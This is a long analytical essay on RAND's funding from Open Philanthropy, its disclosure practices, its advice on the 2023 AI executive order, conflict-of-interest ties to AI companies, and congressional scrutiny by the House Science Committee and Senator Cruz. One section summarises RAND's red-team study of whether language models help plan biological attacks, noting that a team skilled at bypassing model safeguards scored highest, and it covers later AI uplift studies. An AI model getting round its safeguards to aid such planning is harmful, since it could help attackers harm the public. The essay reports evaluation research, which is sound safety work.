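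The page for the October gift probably went up after mid-December. In its October article, Politico counted $5.5 million for AI and $10 million for biosecurity, and RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, answered questions about an "influx of more than $15 million". Politico gave the same total in its December report on the executive order, according to the summary republished by the Lifeboat Foundation. With the October gift, the total would have been $26 million. The reporter could have missed the page, but had been following this money for months.

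The December figure therefore most likely combined AI and biosecurity money. Its similarity to the $16 million Open Philanthropy gave for AI alone is a coincidence.

The published figure for the biosecurity gift also rose, from $10 million in Politico's October 2023 article to $16.5 million on Good Ventures' page now. The foundation was open about the gift, but someone who checked only once could have got the wrong amount.

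#### What tax law requires

A charity such as RAND must give the Internal Revenue Service the names of its large donors on a schedule attached to its annual return, but the public copy can leave the names out. RAND could therefore comply with this rule without telling the public that Open Philanthropy funded it.

A private foundation must publish a list of the grants it pays, so Good Ventures' payments to RAND appear in the tax records that Grantable compiles. Tax law therefore made these gifts public, but through the donor's return and only after a long delay. A foundation that reports by calendar year has until mid-May of the following year to file and can extend that to November, so a payment made in April 2023 might not have shown up until late 2024. Even then, the entry would have listed "general support" and not mentioned AI.

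#### RAND's own donor lists

The earliest dated public sign of the new money was the fundraising announcement of 18 May 2023, in which RAND thanked Open Philanthropy and four other foundations together for supporting research to improve "health, education, safety, and well-being". A reader would not have guessed from this that much of Open Philanthropy's money was for AI policy. RAND also kept a fuller list of the fundraising campaign's supporters, updated each spring, but one edition stops at December 2022, so it omits all the gifts in dispute.

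When the campaign ended in November 2024, RAND (2024) again thanked its notable grantmakers. It named four of the five foundations from the earlier list (Arnold Ventures, the Gates Foundation, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation and the Wallace Foundation) but not Open Philanthropy, which had given RAND tens of millions of dollars by then. The same announcement credited the campaign with expanding research on "governing emerging technology", which Open Philanthropy had been funding.

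The omission was odd, even for a list of "notable" contributions that didn't claim to be complete, and RAND gave no reason for it. RAND may have wanted to avoid political scrutiny, since the omission came ten weeks after Cruz's letter and three weeks after Donald Trump won the election. Or it may not have counted all of the foundation's later gifts towards the campaign.

### Readers of RAND's reports

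In the standard description of its research, RAND promises to disclose "the source of funding of published research". It also says it avoids conflicts of interest by training staff, screening projects and requiring disclosure. How informative the funding disclosures are depends on what RAND counts as a source.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), published in May 2024, is a long report on how AI companies can stop attackers from stealing their models. Jeff Alstott co-wrote it. The funding statement reads, in full: "Funding for this work was provided by gifts from RAND supporters." That rules out a government contract or a commission from an AI company, but it does not name the supporters.

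In the report's acknowledgements, the authors thanked Holden Karnofsky, among others, for help with "editing, reviewing, and strategic thinking". Seven months earlier, Politico had described Karnofsky as Open Philanthropy's former chief executive and its director of AI strategy. The report gives no employer for him or anyone else on the list, so only a reader who already knew the field would have seen the connection. RAND revised the report in June 2024, partly to add acknowledgements. None of this proves that Open Philanthropy's money paid for the report, but it is a reason to ask whether it did.

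Two years later, the wording was longer but no more specific. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), published in August, attributes its funding to "income from operations and gifts and grants from philanthropic supporters". The web page for *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), published two weeks earlier, has no funding statement.

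RAND also lists such work in a catalogue, *Philanthropically Supported Research*, which has 694 entries. According to its introduction, findings don't necessarily reflect the preferences of "clients, donors, or supporters". Knowing that gifts paid for a report is helpful, but readers also need to know who the donors were to judge whether it might be biased.

This wording is easiest to defend if Matheny pools discretionary gifts from many donors of similar size in one research fund. No particular donor has then paid for any particular report, and naming one might suggest control that the donor never had. Where one foundation supplied a large share, RAND could say so in a sentence and add that the foundation had no say over the findings. No law requires this, but RAND promises in its own policy to disclose its funding sources, and "gifts from RAND supporters" meets that promise only on a generous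 reading.

### Congress

RAND staff use the same footnote in their testimony. It repeats the promise to disclose who funds published research, but adds that the testimony "is not a research publication", so the promise doesn't cover it. The footnote also says that witnesses "routinely draw on relevant research conducted in the organization". A senator could therefore hear conclusions from donor-funded research without getting even the general funding statement that a report would include.

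Matheny used the footnote on 8 March 2023, the month before the first of the AI gifts, when there was little to disclose. Alstott used the same footnote on 19 September, five months after that gift, and his statement to the subcommittee named no donor. The *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), prepared for Matheny's appearance before the House science committee in June, described RAND as a "nonprofit, nonpartisan research organization" and listed his earlier jobs.

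#### What witnesses must disclose

A House rule, often called "Truth in Testimony", requires witnesses from outside government to list federal grants and contracts related to the hearing, as well as money from foreign governments, for roughly the previous three years. They must also say whether they are directors, officers or advisers of an organisation with an interest in the subject. For example, RAND's 2022 filing for a congressional hearing listed about twenty federal clients.

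The House disclosure rule for witnesses doesn't cover gifts from American foundations, so it did not require Matheny to mention money from Open Philanthropy in June, whatever the amount. Legislators wrote the rule when they were mostly worried about witnesses who depended on federal grants. The House later added money from foreign governments, but it has never added money from domestic donors.

The Senate's standing rules make witnesses submit a written statement in advance, but they don't require them to say who funds their organisation. Individual committees can ask for more.

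#### The licensing proposal

Formal testimony was public, but some of Alstott's other advice to Congress was not. On 19 April 2023, the day Matheny testified to a Senate armed services subcommittee, Alstott emailed a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI to several members of the Omidyar Network, a set of policy groups established by eBay's founder. He wrote that he had already shared it with about "40 Hill staffers of both parties". He described it as "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet".

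Hiday confirmed the email to Politico and said Alstott wanted the document kept private because it wasn't final. That's a normal reason to hold back a draft, but dozens of congressional aides had apparently already received it, and nobody else could check its arguments or ask who had paid for the work.

The email also seems to conflict with the statement on RAND's FAQ page that "We do not advocate for specific policies", since a detailed plan for a licensing law is a specific policy. Sending such a plan to congressional aides could count as lobbying, depending on whether they had asked for it. A charity may do a limited amount of lobbying, so the email doesn't show that RAND broke the law.

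### The White House

No public record shows what RAND told the White House about its donors. Some officials would already have known that the foundation backed Matheny's work, almost certainly including Ben Buchanan, who had worked at Matheny's Georgetown centre. Bruce Reed, or a Commerce Department lawyer reading a draft, might not have known.

#### Lobbying law

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 is the rule that comes closest to covering the drafting of the order. Unlike the tax limits on charities' lobbying, it covers attempts to influence executive orders. Under the Act, contacting anyone who works in the Executive Office of the President can count as lobbying.

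One of the act's exceptions fits RAND's description of events quite well. Information doesn't count as lobbying if an official asked for something specific and the answer was in writing. A memo answering "What computing threshold should we use?" would easily qualify. A draft that nobody had requested would not, nor would a phone call urging officials to adopt a reporting rule. Another exception covers communications that a federal contract compels, which would matter if a department had asked for the work through an existing agreement. Public testimony is also exempt.

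Even without an exception, RAND would have had to register only if it spent more than $14,000 on lobbying in a quarter, the 2023 threshold for organisations with their own staff lobbyists. At least one employee must also have made more than one lobbying contact and spent at least a fifth of their working time, about one day a week, on lobbying over three months. An intense summer of drafting might have met the time threshold, but RAND has not published how many hours its staff spent.

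Even if RAND had registered to lobby, it probably wouldn't have had to name Open Philanthropy. An organisation that lobbies for itself names itself as the client. It must name an outside funder only if the funder gave more than $5,000 in a quarter towards the lobbying and took an active part in planning, supervising or controlling it. Open Philanthropy let Matheny decide how to spend the money, and there is no evidence that the foundation helped run any contacts with officials.

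#### The rules for federal research centres

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's rulebook for contracts, sets a stricter duty for RAND's four government-sponsored centres. They must be free of organisational conflicts of interest and disclose their affairs fully to their sponsoring agencies. Sponsors give these centres unusual access to plans and data, and in return want to know who else might be influencing them.

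Whether that duty covers Open Philanthropy's gifts is debatable, because it applies to the centres and the foundation gave its money to RAND's president for other work. On a narrow reading, the duty doesn't extend to a gift to a different part of RAND. The broader reading is closer to the rule's purpose, since a sponsor would want to know that the president of the parent organisation had received a large sum from a donor with strong views on a subject the centre might study. The agreements between RAND and its sponsors could settle the question either way.

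If the duty applied, RAND had to give the information to the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, not to the White House. The rule would matter most if Homeland Security had asked for RAND's advice on the order through its own centre.

### Was it enough to follow the rules?

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought the funding was not disclosed. "It's all kind of hidden", he told Politico two weeks before Biden signed the order. He said Open Philanthropy could steer Congress towards certain policies without legislators knowing about the conflicts of interest involved.

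Venkatasubramanian's claim is too strong if taken literally. Politico could report the April gift because it was public, and Open Philanthropy's page gave more information than any disclosure the law required. But he had a point about the people receiving the advice. To learn about the funding, a Senate aide reading Alstott's testimony would have had to suspect that a foundation was involved, guess which one, and search its website. Few people check who funds a witness from a famous research organisation that describes itself as nonpartisan.

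David Skaggs, a former congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for "full disclosure" in the same article. He was referring to fellows in congressional offices, not to the gifts to RAND. Open Philanthropy paid those fellows' salaries through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had helped to create. Horizon also placed AI fellows at RAND, so the foundation's money reached RAND that way as well as through the discretionary gifts. Skaggs's concern that an intermediary can obscure where money comes from applies to those RAND fellows too, but less well to gifts the foundation announced under its own name.

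The need for disclosure also depends on what kind of advice RAND gave. According to the conservative site Liberty Nation, an AI researcher told Politico that RAND had gone beyond a "technical assistance operation" to become an "influence operation" because it was the first to recommend key provisions. A donor's known views are useful information when an adviser recommends which dangers the president should deal with first, because that is a judgement about priorities. They aren't needed to check a technical calculation, such as converting chip speeds into operations per second.

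Hiday told Politico that RAND had "strict guidelines" that prevented any funder from influencing its analysis. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) reported that in December he described RAND's purpose as researching important current topics and sharing the results. Officials can't test the claim of independence unless they know who the funders are, though if it's right, they lose little by not knowing. An organisation confident of its independence also has little reason not to name its funders.

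A better defence, at least for the public testimony, is that people could judge the proposals on their merits. Matheny and Alstott set out their main ideas there months or weeks before the signing, and anyone could read the final order. Companies, campaigners and rival experts could attack a threshold of 10^26 operations without knowing anything about RAND's finances. This defence doesn't cover the licensing proposal that Alstott wanted kept offline, or the drafts that RAND staff reportedly sent to the White House.

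It also assumes that enough independent experts were willing to object. Brendan Bordelon, the Politico reporter behind the December story, doubted this when Schreckinger interviewed him for *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023). He said Open Philanthropy funded so many Washington think tanks that it was hard to get sceptics of its priorities to speak on the record. He gave no names or numbers, so it's difficult to know how widespread the problem was. If he was right, publishing the gifts would not have been enough to get the advice properly tested.

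On the known facts, RAND probably complied with the public disclosure rules but told its audiences less than it should have. It could have fixed this by adding one line to Alstott's September testimony saying that Open Philanthropy had given RAND's president $5.5 million for work on emerging technology.

### What has changed since

RAND now names the foundation in one place, its current list of funders, updated in October 2026. There it describes the National Philanthropic Trust's unrestricted gift "as recommended by Coefficient Giving". The list includes every donor who gave at least $100,000 in fiscal 2025, but it doesn't show how much each gave or connect donors to reports.

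Without RAND's note in brackets, a reader could not trace that gift to Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation from the tax records. When Good Ventures paid RAND directly, its own tax return listed RAND as the recipient, but the trust's public return lists the grant and doesn't have to identify who recommended it. The same list has a second entry for the National Philanthropic Trust, under gifts for specified purposes, but RAND doesn't say who recommended that money.

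## Did the funding affect RAND's independence?

Open Philanthropy's money probably changed what RAND studied, but there is little evidence that it affected its researchers' conclusions. Critics say that the gifts pulled RAND towards catastrophic risks and away from the harms AI already causes, that RAND served AI companies tied to its donors, and that effective altruists brought their own outlook into a neutral institution.

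According to CryptoRank's *RAND's Role in Shaping Biden's AI Policy*, a second-hand account, at least one RAND employee was uneasy too, telling an all-hands meeting in October 2023 that the connection with Open Philanthropy might damage RAND's reputation for rigour and objectivity. One employee's comment doesn't show how common the worry was, but it was sensible because RAND's reputation is a large part of what it sells to the government. By the same account, RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, did not directly address the point about objectivity when he replied to the wider criticism.

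### Catastrophes and present harms

Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, repeated Politico's version of the complaint about priorities. Critics feared that talk of long-term risks would distract Congress from rules that would immediately restrain technology companies, such as rules on biased software or misinformation.

The gifts pushed RAND towards catastrophic risks, which were already a priority for Matheny and dominated his and Alstott's proposals to Congress. It's harder to show that RAND neglected anything else as a result. The gifts came on top of its government contracts, so RAND didn't have to cancel other studies to accept them. The best evidence of RAND's work on present harms is a letter from Ted Cruz, who objected to that work as well. The letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, lists two Homeland Security contracts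 from 2021 and 2022 for research on misinformation, a May 2023 report on the metaverse, and the April 2024 paper on generative AI and false information.

A subtler version of the complaint is more convincing. Congressional staff have limited time for AI, and Open Philanthropy was funding several of the people and organizations they heard from. Lazzaro notes that the three senators leading on AI legislation under Chuck Schumer (Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young) each had a fellow funded by the foundation. If those fellows and RAND all raised the same dangers, other subjects could get less attention even if RAND never dropped a project. That didn't obviously happen with the executive order, which had whole sections on workers, civil rights and privacy.

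### Ties to AI companies

Cruz wrote that RAND had "personal and financial connections" to Anthropic and OpenAI. The main ones are below, along with Matheny's seat at the Horizon Institute, a nonprofit.

| Person | Position | Outside tie | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | Open Philanthropy's main donor | Investor in Anthropic | Invested in early 2021; moved the stake to his charity in 2025 |
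| Jason Matheny | RAND's president | Trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Announced in September 2023; left in December 2023 |
| Jason Matheny | RAND's president | Board member of the Horizon Institute | On the board in September 2024 |
| Tasha McCauley | Adjunct senior management scientist at RAND | OpenAI board member | Left the board in November 2023 |
| Holden Karnofsky | Former chief executive of Open Philanthropy | OpenAI board member; husband of Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei | Left the board in 2021 |

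#### Matheny's seat on the Anthropic trust

Matheny's trusteeship is the most serious of these ties. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a trust of five members with no financial interest in the company. They can choose and remove some of the company's directors, and were to elect a majority of the board within four years. Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search.

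According to Cruz's letter, the announcement came on 19 September 2023, the day Alstott testified to the Senate. RAND's president was therefore helping to oversee an AI company while his staff advised the White House on rules for that company and its competitors.

Matheny's roles at RAND and as an Anthropic trustee could conflict, even though he had no shares in the company and the trustees' legal task was to make it weigh the public interest against its investors' returns. The trust was entitled to advance notice of some major company decisions, and a trustee would naturally want the company to do well.

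Matheny stepped down from Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in December 2023. Anthropic said he left "to preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with RAND's policy work, according to the LessWrong post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. His term was due to end on 31 December anyway, according to VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*, so he may simply not have stayed for another. Terms lasted a year, so he could have held the seat since early 2023, although the first terms may have been shorter.

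Anthropic gave a good reason for Matheny's departure as a trustee, but that reason had applied for months. RAND had been proposing rules for large AI developers since at least April 2023, and Biden had already signed the order when Matheny left that December. In September 2024, Cruz wrongly described Matheny as still a trustee.

#### Horizon, OpenAI and Moskovitz

Open Philanthropy funded both RAND, which Matheny led, and the Horizon Institute, where he sat on the board. Horizon placed AI fellows in Congress and at RAND. Some of the fellows the foundation paid for had come from an AI company. According to Lazzaro, the fellow in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office had worked at OpenAI just before that. This is decent evidence of a close network, but it doesn't show that anyone in it was working for OpenAI's benefit.

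McCauley's positions are much weaker evidence. Cruz didn't claim that she had worked on the executive order. She also left OpenAI's board after it tried to remove the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and that attempt makes it seem less likely that she was looking after the company's interests.

Moskovitz had money at stake in 2023 because he still held the Anthropic investment that the Washington Examiner described. But that investment could explain RAND's advice only if the rules helped Anthropic.

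#### Who would have gained from the reporting rules?

Cruz argued that the order would "protect powerful and established AI companies". Regulation can have this effect. If complying with a rule costs every company $2 million a year, a company with billions in revenue can easily afford it, but a start-up with $5 million might have to close. When an industry influences rules to its own advantage in this way, economists call it regulatory capture.

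The reporting requirements were a poor way to burden smaller competitors. Their main threshold was higher than the training compute of any known model, so a start-up training a smaller model would have had nothing to report. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have had to file the reports. A company with that aim would have asked for a lower threshold. RAND did suggest a lower one for computing clusters, but the White House didn't adopt it.

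There are better arguments for Cruz's side. Computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold would eventually cover newer companies. The largest developers had already agreed to much of the required work in their voluntary commitments of July 2023, while a later competitor with no safety staff would have had more to do. Anthropic might have gained from this, since it presents itself as an unusually careful company.

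The capture argument is strongest against licensing, which Matheny and Alstott had both favoured. Established companies could probably get a licence more easily than newcomers, and developers who publish their weights for anyone to use might not get one at all. But licensing would also have let officials block Anthropic's next model, and the order did not create a licensing system. Nobody has produced evidence that Moskovitz or Anthropic asked RAND for any of these proposals.

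### Effective altruism inside RAND

VentureBeat quotes Politico's description of Matheny and Alstott as "well-known effective altruists". RAND's report on protecting model weights had five authors, and VentureBeat found that all of them had strong connections to effective altruism. One was Sella Nevo, then director of RAND's Meselson Center. VentureBeat also found that gifts from donors including Open Philanthropy paid for both the centre and the report, though the published report doesn't name the donors.

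Nevo told VentureBeat that these connections were no surprise. Until recently, he said, effective altruists had been among the main groups working on AI safety and security, so anyone with long experience in the field had probably dealt with them. He disliked the "conspiratorial tone" of Politico's article and said that advising policymakers "is literally what we do". He also said his centre had no direct part in the executive order and hadn't known about it, though the centre's research might have indirectly influenced some parts of the order.

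Nevo is probably right about hiring. If RAND had advertised in 2022 for someone who had spent years thinking about the theft of AI models, many of the qualified applicants would have known the movement well. That explains how the outlook spread to RAND, but it could still do harm there. When most of a team already believes that unlikely catastrophes deserve the greatest effort, nobody may think to ask whether the money would do more good elsewhere. Reviewers from other parts of RAND could raise that question if they felt free to do so.

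It's also debatable how neutral RAND was before the funding, since it has always taken on some of its clients' concerns. Researchers who spend their careers on Air Force contracts, for example, tend to think air power is important, and few people call that an ideology. Effective altruism is different mainly because most officials in 2023 wouldn't have recognised it. An unnamed policy expert told VentureBeat that people in policy "are wrong" not to expect ideological agendas in AI.

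The accusation has since broadened. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Donald Trump, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" financed by effective altruist billionaires, including Moskovitz. The gifts to RAND are not enough evidence for a claim that broad. People have many reasons to distrust AI that have nothing to do with think tanks, such as fear for their jobs and privacy.

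### Changing researchers' minds, or choosing the researchers

Imagine a researcher who thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that AI will help someone carry out a major biological attack. A donor gives her a large grant, and in her next report she puts the chance at 1 in 10. If she has no new evidence, the money has probably corrupted her work.

A donor can change a debate without changing what any researcher writes. If a donor talks to ten researchers and funds only the two who already believe the chance is 1 in 10, both can keep writing what they think and truthfully deny that anyone influenced them. But officials will then read more reports from those two and fewer from the other eight.

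Some evidence would help show whether Open Philanthropy funded researchers who already shared its views or pressured them to change their findings. If the researchers held their views before the money came, the donor probably chose them for those views. Drafts that became more alarming after a conversation with the donor would suggest pressure, as would a grant that ended after an unwelcome result. Comparing the findings of donor-funded and government-funded teams at RAND on the same question would also help.

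The public evidence suggests that Open Philanthropy chose to fund RAND because Matheny already shared its concerns, not that the money changed RAND's views. Matheny held his views on catastrophic risk before the AI gifts, and his outlook had already appealed to Open Philanthropy in 2019. No published email or draft shows the foundation asking RAND to change a finding.

This clears RAND's researchers of the worst suspicion, but it's less reassuring for anyone who relies on RAND as a whole for balanced advice. An organisation whose staff are all honest can still lean heavily towards one donor's concerns.

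### The biological attack study

RAND's research on AI and biological weapons is a useful test of its independence. Matheny and Open Philanthropy both worried about this danger, so a donor seeking alarming conclusions would have wanted them on this subject.

RAND published an interim report in October 2023. Thirteen days before Biden signed the order, RAND introduced the work to policymakers in a newsletter, *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023). In it, RAND warned that language models could produce "concerning outputs" that might help someone plan an attack, but left open how much this mattered.

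Mouton, Lucas and Guest published the full results in January 2024 in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. They tested whether models available in summer 2023 helped people plan an attack better than the internet alone did. They recruited 45 researchers, 27 from RAND and 18 from the company Gryphon Scientific, to play the attackers in teams of three.

#### Design and scoring

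Twelve of the fifteen teams made up the main experiment, which used four fictional scenarios, including one about a doomsday cult and one about a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and language model A, and one had the internet and language model B. Mouton and colleagues did not name the models. They assigned teams at random and gave them seven weeks to write a plan, with no more than 80 hours of work per person. Each team was meant to include a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone who knew language models.

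Eight experts then judged the plans, four on the biology and four on the operation. They scored the plans from 1 (completely unworkable) to 9 (flawless), met for two days to discuss their disagreements, and scored them again.

Mouton and colleagues combined the two scores into a measure of viability:

viability = √(biological score × operational score)

A plan that scores 3 on both has a viability of 3, while one that scores 5 and 1 has a viability of only 2.2, although its ordinary average is also 3. The lower score makes sense because an attack needs both parts to work.

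#### Results

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and model A | Internet and model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Teams with a model averaged 3.30, 0.22 points worse than teams without one. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this big about 64 per cent of the time (p = 0.64). Neither model had a significant effect on its own, and no team wrote a plan that the experts considered satisfactory.

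The other three teams worked on the third scenario with a model. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third was skilled at bypassing the models' safeguards and scored 5.24, the highest of all. Mouton and colleagues attributed this to the team's careful reading of scientific papers, not its use of the model. That team also started late and skipped the experts' discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

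Mouton and colleagues estimated that their small experiment could detect a difference of about 1 point, but that they would have needed ten times as many teams to confirm one of 0.22. Differences between the teams seem to have mattered more than access to a model. Model A also refused many questions, so the results are little evidence about a model without safeguards. The researchers wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

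RAND's publicity was less careful. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quotes the conclusion that language models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack". A study of twelve teams can't establish that. RAND's overstatement played down the risk, whereas critics of its donors would expect RAND to exaggerate it.

#### What the study says about independence

RAND's leaders clearly influenced the choice of subject. Mouton and colleagues thanked Alstott for overseeing the research portfolio and Matheny for emphasising the importance of work on AI and biological risks. The money came from "gifts from RAND supporters and income from operations", which may or may not have included funding from Open Philanthropy.

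RAND then published a result that made the danger look less urgent and promoted it in another newsletter, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024). Some effective altruists also spread the news. One who had shared earlier claims about the risk posted *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* on the movement's forum and thought it "important to boost this negative result". Open Philanthropy made another AI gift to RAND three months later, and more after that, so it evidently didn't punish RAND for the finding.

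The result is weaker evidence than the decision to publish it, because such a small experiment was likely to find nothing unless the models made a big difference. A critic can also point out that RAND published the worrying half of the research before the order and the reassuring half after it. The timing has a plausible innocent explanation, since RAND probably didn't have final scores by mid-October. Teams were still questioning the models on 22 September, and the experts had to judge the plans after that. But RAND could have waited and published everything together.

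### What later studies found

When the results came out, RAND's Christopher Mouton warned that future models might be able to do what the 2023 models couldn't. By the end of 2025, Brent and McKelvey, also at RAND, thought this had happened. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), they put questions to three models from 2024 and concluded that the models could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon. They argued that earlier safety assessments had relied too heavily on the need for hands-on laboratory skill as a barrier.

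The later paper doesn't refute the 2024 study, because it used newer models and examined the quality of their answers without comparing people who had a model with people who had only the internet. But RAND has now published both reassuring and alarming conclusions under the same president, which would be strange if a donor were dictating them.

Two studies from February 2026 made the comparison, with differing results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) tested beginners on biology problems at a computer. Those with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks that had expert scores. The models often did even better alone, so the beginners weren't getting the most out of them.

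*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 beginners spent eight weeks in a real laboratory on tasks that modelled the steps needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the 77 people with language models, 4 completed the core steps, compared with 5 of the 76 without. The models had no safety classifiers, so refusals are a less likely explanation for this result than in RAND's study. People with the models tended to get further through the tasks, and a combined analysis estimated the benefit at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from somewhat harmful to 2.6 times. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

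Laboratory work was evidently still an obstacle for beginners in mid-2025, which counts against Brent and McKelvey's view. That obstacle may not stop trained biologists, and models have improved a great deal since that trial. In tests Anthropic reported in 2026, biologists with doctorates did significantly better with AI than with the internet alone, though even their best plans weren't fully workable. RAND has since tested whether seven AI agents could choose the right specialised biology software for a task. That software normally takes expertise to use, so capable agents could remove another barrier for beginners.

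## What did Congress ask of RAND and of the standards agency?

On 14 December 2023, six members of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST, the standards agency, about AI safety research awards it planned to make without an announced competition. Politico reported that one was meant for RAND. Nine months later, Senator Ted Cruz asked RAND to explain its part in the executive order and gave it two weeks to answer. Neither a NIST award to RAND under that plan nor a reply to Cruz has become public.

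### The planned awards

The Biden administration announced a new AI Safety Institute within NIST on 1 November 2023, according to a written exchange between the committee and NIST (2024). The next day, NIST staff told the committee's staff that they intended to give AI safety grants to two outside groups. Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* attributes this to Heather Vaughan, a spokesperson for the committee's chairman, Frank Lucas. She said there had been no apparent competition, public posting or notice of funding. NIST then did not mention the plan at a public listening session on 17 November or at a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December.

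The letter went to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, three days after that briefing. Three Republicans (Lucas, Mike Collins and Jay Obernolte) and three Democrats (Zoe Lofgren, Haley Stevens and Valerie Foushee) signed it. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence* (2023), from Foushee's office, lists them as the chairs and senior Democrats of the full committee and two of its subcommittees.

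They also criticized the research itself, writing that findings in AI safety were "often self-referential" and that the field disagreed about its own scope and definitions. They warned that good tests for successive generations of language models could take years to develop and that NIST should not rush. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* describes the kinds of project they wanted NIST to avoid, including work hidden by corporate secrecy and evaluations that lack validity, meaning that they don't measure what they're supposed to measure. For example, counting a chatbot's alarming sentences about viruses is not a valid test of whether it would help anyone make one.

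The six members asked NIST for a briefing on how it would award the money. They didn't name the two groups, but in a footnote they cited a RAND report on AI and biosecurity as an example of work that had not gone through academic peer review. The report was evidently the October 2023 interim report on biological attacks.

RAND objected to the footnote. *Congress Warns Science Agency Over AI Grant To Techlinked Think Tank* (technoartistsnews, 2023), a reworded copy of Politico's updated story, reports that RAND spokesperson Erin Dick accused the committee of misrepresenting the report. She said it had passed RAND's usual quality checks, which include peer review. Both sides could be right, because RAND arranges the reviews of its own reports, while a journal's editor picks the referees and can refuse to publish. I think the members had the stronger case only on the narrow point that no journal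 had vetted the report.

### Was RAND one of the two?

Politico had two unnamed sources for RAND's involvement, an AI researcher and an AI policy professional at a major technology company. Vaughan would neither confirm nor deny it. RAND disputed the criticism of its report but didn't answer questions about a partnership with NIST. NIST said "no determinations have been made" and that it was exploring a competitive process.

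RAND was probably in line for an award, since both sources reportedly knew about the plan and nobody denied it. But the policy professional was not neutral, because they worked for a company in the industry that the institute was going to test and had complained that people worried about existential risk had no benchmarks.

If the sources were right, RAND had helped write an order that gave NIST a great deal of AI work, and NIST then planned to pay RAND for some of that work without inviting other bids. Federal contracting rules restrict such arrangements because a company that helps specify a job can shape it to suit itself. Those rules don't apply directly to research grants, but grants raise the same concern.

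NIST had reason to hurry, because a grant competition can take months and the order had set a deadline for NIST's guidance on red-team testing. It was also short of money. For fiscal 2025 it asked for $50 million for the institute and related AI work, an increase of $41.7 million, which implies it had been spending about $8.3 million. Open Philanthropy's 2023 gifts to RAND for AI were nearly twice that. NIST would naturally look to an organisation that had already hired the researchers, which is one way a donor's money can affect public policy without the donor asking for anything.

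#### What NIST did next

NIST spokesperson Jennifer Huergo confirmed that the agency had received the letter and said it would respond "through the appropriate channels", according to a WIRED story republished by AIPressRoom. On 19 December NIST asked outside experts and companies for advice on evaluating and red-teaming AI models. It's unclear whether the request was a response to the letter.

NIST's later awards and notices look more open. In October 2024 it gave $6 million over two years for a centre on AI evaluation, with most of the work in Pittsburgh. The money went through a standing research grant programme (HigherGov, 2024). By early 2025 NIST was publicly looking for organisations to help it test how well AI models write software and do AI research. The House letter may have encouraged this openness, though NIST would have needed open procedures anyway as the institute grew.

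This evidence does not rule out that RAND received NIST money for AI. For instance, NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025) concerns a contract awarded that August on a subject RAND knows well, and RAND could have competed for it.

The committee kept asking about the institute. After a hearing in May 2024, Lucas sent NIST seven written questions. In two of them, he asked why the institute needed $50 million and why it had taken until 21 May to publish a statement of its vision. NIST replied that the institute's director had only started in February and needed time to hire staff and consult people. Lucas didn't ask about the two planned awards.

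The signatories objected to how the institute would spend its money, and at least one of them, Obernolte, wanted it to last. In June 2026 the committee voted unanimously for his bill to establish the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee postponed a decision on possible changes to the center's funding.

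### Cruz's questions to RAND

In July, Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported on Cruz's letters about AI fellows, which began with questions about the government's own staff. In his letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, he pointed out that the order required more than 100 actions. The White House said agencies had finished everything due within 180 days, but they had hired only 150 people for AI work. Cruz asked who had done the rest of the work.

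Cruz suspected the fellows, and cited a New York Post report that Dustin Moskovitz was funding some of them at the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the Commerce Department. It was reasonable to ask about this, but Cruz blamed large AI companies, whereas Moskovitz is an individual who has invested in an AI company.

On 13 September Senator Cruz wrote to Jason Matheny, asking for documents and written answers by 27 September. He also invited anyone with inside knowledge to contact his office. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) summarises the five requests. The last column below is an assessment of what each request could have revealed.

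| Cruz's request | What an answer could have shown |
|---|---|
| Explain RAND's role in drafting the order | Which provisions RAND worked on, and who asked it to |
| Identify staff who advised on the order, recent hires from government, and people another organisation had paid for their work at RAND | Who did the drafting, and whether outside funders paid any of them directly |
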